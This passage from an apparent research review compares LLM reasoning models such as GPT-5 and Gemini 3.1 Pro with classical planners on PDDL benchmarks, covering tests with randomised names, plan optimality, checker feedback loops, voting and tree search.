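The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times. They lagged furthest behind in Rovers and also did poorly in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be pushed out, so a planner has to foresee the mistake.

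Reasoning models no longer fail just because a plan is long. GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions. A model would need about 99.96% accuracy per action to have an even chance of getting a plan of that length right.

The planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. The comparison also covers only whether plans are valid, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be provably the shortest.

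### Random names

Models might do well because they know what words such as "stack" and "truck" usually mean. Corrêa and colleagues therefore replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. This makes no difference to the planners. The models lost ground, though the strongest lost the least:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
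| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Scores rose in a few domains after the renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in Transport, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. Renaming adds no information, so these gains came from chance or from longer reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its 65,536-token limit.

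Even with random names, a model may recognise a domain from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues could check this in Gemini 3.1 Pro because its reasoning is visible. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success depended on recalling familiar domains, the renaming should have hurt it much more in the four it did not identify. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the identified domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

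That is good evidence against simple recall, but none of the domains were written from scratch for the test. The competition domains were public before the models' training ended, and a model could have learned ways of solving them without naming them in its reasoning.

Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as rules for changing a graph, in which the table is a root node and each tower is a branch, and removing all mention of blocks. In this version, Gemini 3 Pro began to fail at building towers of about 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. With the ordinary description, it solved some problems with more than 100 blocks.

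Weaker setups still depend heavily on familiar names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed Blocksworld's terms in stages, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but wrote more malformed and illegal actions as the names became less familiar. Its output was limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that Gemini used on renamed tasks.

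### A less favourable benchmark

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, a study first posted in July 2025, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They gave nine models 93 problems from five older competition domains. The prompt contained the PDDL files and asked for a plan with a reason for every action. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by three of the models and by Fast Downward, which had ten minutes per problem:

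| Domain | Fast Downward | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 100 | 0 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Blocksworld | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 100 | 85 | 85 | 70 |
| Tidybot (tidying a house) | 89.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All problems | 97.8 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, before GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Thinking mode helped Claude most in Blocksworld and hardly at all in the two hardest domains. o1 sometimes labeled a solvable problem unsolvable and returned no plan.

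Goebel and Zips report overall percentages similar to those of Corrêa and colleagues, but on much easier tasks. The planner LAMA, which both groups tested (Goebel and Zips by running Fast Downward with its settings), solved 98% of the problems in the older domains but 57% of the 360 new tasks, despite having three times as long for the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68% on the new tasks is therefore a far stronger result than o1's 63% on the older ones. The July study mainly describes the previous generation of models, but it also showed that success in Blocksworld and Elevator was a poor guide to success in Barman or Tidybot. That warning still matters, and the newer test includes neither Barman nor Tidybot among its eight domains.

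### Are the plans short?

Bohnet and colleagues also compared the length of Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the shortest possible. They designed their problems so that a formula gives the minimum:

*C* = Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1),

where the sum runs over the *n* blocks that the goal mentions and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b*. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. For the 50-block problem above, that gives 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

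Gemini reportedly wrote the shortest possible plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA failed or gave longer plans on problems with more than about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

Their more detailed results are less impressive. Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems in this set, but a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks instead of one, it still found a valid plan for about 58%, but a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

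Beating general-purpose planners here also doesn't require much search. A solver that already has the method can clear each goal block in turn and stack it, as the formula does, while the planners had to find that structure by searching.

### Adding a checker

The best-tested way to improve a reasoning model from outside is to return its failed plans with errors, as LLM-Modulo does. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, put o1-preview in such a loop on their hardest test sets. The table shows the percentage solved and the total cost of each set:

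| Test set | One attempt | With a checker | Rounds | Cost, one attempt | Cost, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more actions | 23.7 | 98.2 | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64 | 94 | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 10 | 65 | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4 | 15.5 | 4 | $131 | $535 |

o1-preview probably made good use of the error feedback on Blocksworld, because repeated attempts alone can't explain its result. Seven independent attempts, each with a 23.7% chance of success, would solve at most about 85% of the problems, and fewer if some problems were harder than others. Later attempts must therefore have succeeded more often than the first. GPT-4 had benefited much less from such feedback on easier problems, where its score levelled off at 82%.

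In Sokoban, seven independent attempts could have solved up to 61% of the puzzles, but the feedback loop solved 44%. The model apparently could not solve some puzzles even with feedback. The weaker o1-mini barely improved, from 10.9% to 12.7%.

A cheap model run in a loop with a checker can also match an expensive one. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking.

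### Voting and tree search around a reasoning model

Voting still helps reasoning models in maths. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two ways to use extra computation on AIME competition problems. For three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a majority vote over independent answers beat having the model repeatedly revise its answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so matching answers are easy to count.

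The closest result for planning comes from Chen and colleagues, who got a large gain on trip planning by voting over answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with solved trips in the prompt.

Voting is much less promising for the long plans in the 360-task test, because their steps can have so many valid orders. Even ten towers, dismantled one after another, allow 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. If a model habitually took the towers in the order listed, its plans would match more often, but its mistakes might match too.

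Tree of thoughts needs a lot of compute to make long plans. With the settings used for Game of 24, a plan of 200 actions would take up to 24,900 model calls, each with its own reasoning. One long answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro uses at most 65,536 reasoning tokens. For the search to use no more than that, its 24,900 calls would have to average fewer than three reasoning tokens each.

Tests of tree search on planning are small. Hamm and Ajanovic used 50 short problems per domain, and they may have tested their plain prompt on harder problems than the search. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports a test of RAP with Claude models on ten Blocksworld problems. The researchers considered this too few for strong conclusions about absolute performance. They left out tree of thoughts because they believed nobody had adapted it to Blocksworld, but Liu and colleagues had done so in 2023.

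Handing the model its own search records did not help most of the open models that Huang and colleagues tested either.

Being given the valid moves is not enough for a reasoning model to plan well. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no model, including GPT-5 with thinking, solved a single sliding puzzle when an outside program supplied the valid moves, and that all of them did worse than without it. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 valid moves per puzzle on average and ended only about six moves closer to the goal. Most models kept returning to earlier positions. A search program that kept a list of visited positions could have blocked these repeats, so outer search may still be useful on puzzles of this kind.

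*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 24 planning tasks. Each task came with a current plan, and the model could retry, verify the plan or replace it. Choosing among these options based on one trial of each led to success in 69.9% of later runs, while always verifying succeeded in 77.1%. The difference is uncertain with only 24 tasks, but it suggests that one lucky trial can mislead a program choosing between options.

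### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tested self-consistency, tree of thoughts or guided decoding with a frontier reasoning model that had to write whole plans from a domain's rules, without solved problems from that domain. Corrêa and colleagues came closest to these conditions, but they took only one answer per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 115 tasks, and nobody has reported how many of them it would solve if it had ten attempts at each and VAL picked out a valid plan. That experiment would need no new method and would show the most that any way of choosing among ten complete plans could add.

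Outside users can't run guided decoding on many reasoning models, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and their successors do not return token probabilities, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Open models do provide them, so guided decoding could be tested on an open reasoning model.

Scores on the 360 tasks also seem to be missing for every model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other tests don't fill the gap, because their results depend so much on how the researchers ran the model. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on four PlanBench sets when asked for a plan directly, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same sets. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of PlanBench's Logistics problems, whereas o1-preview had solved 94% in 2024. This may be because GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning, in which case its scores reflect that setting more than the model's ability.
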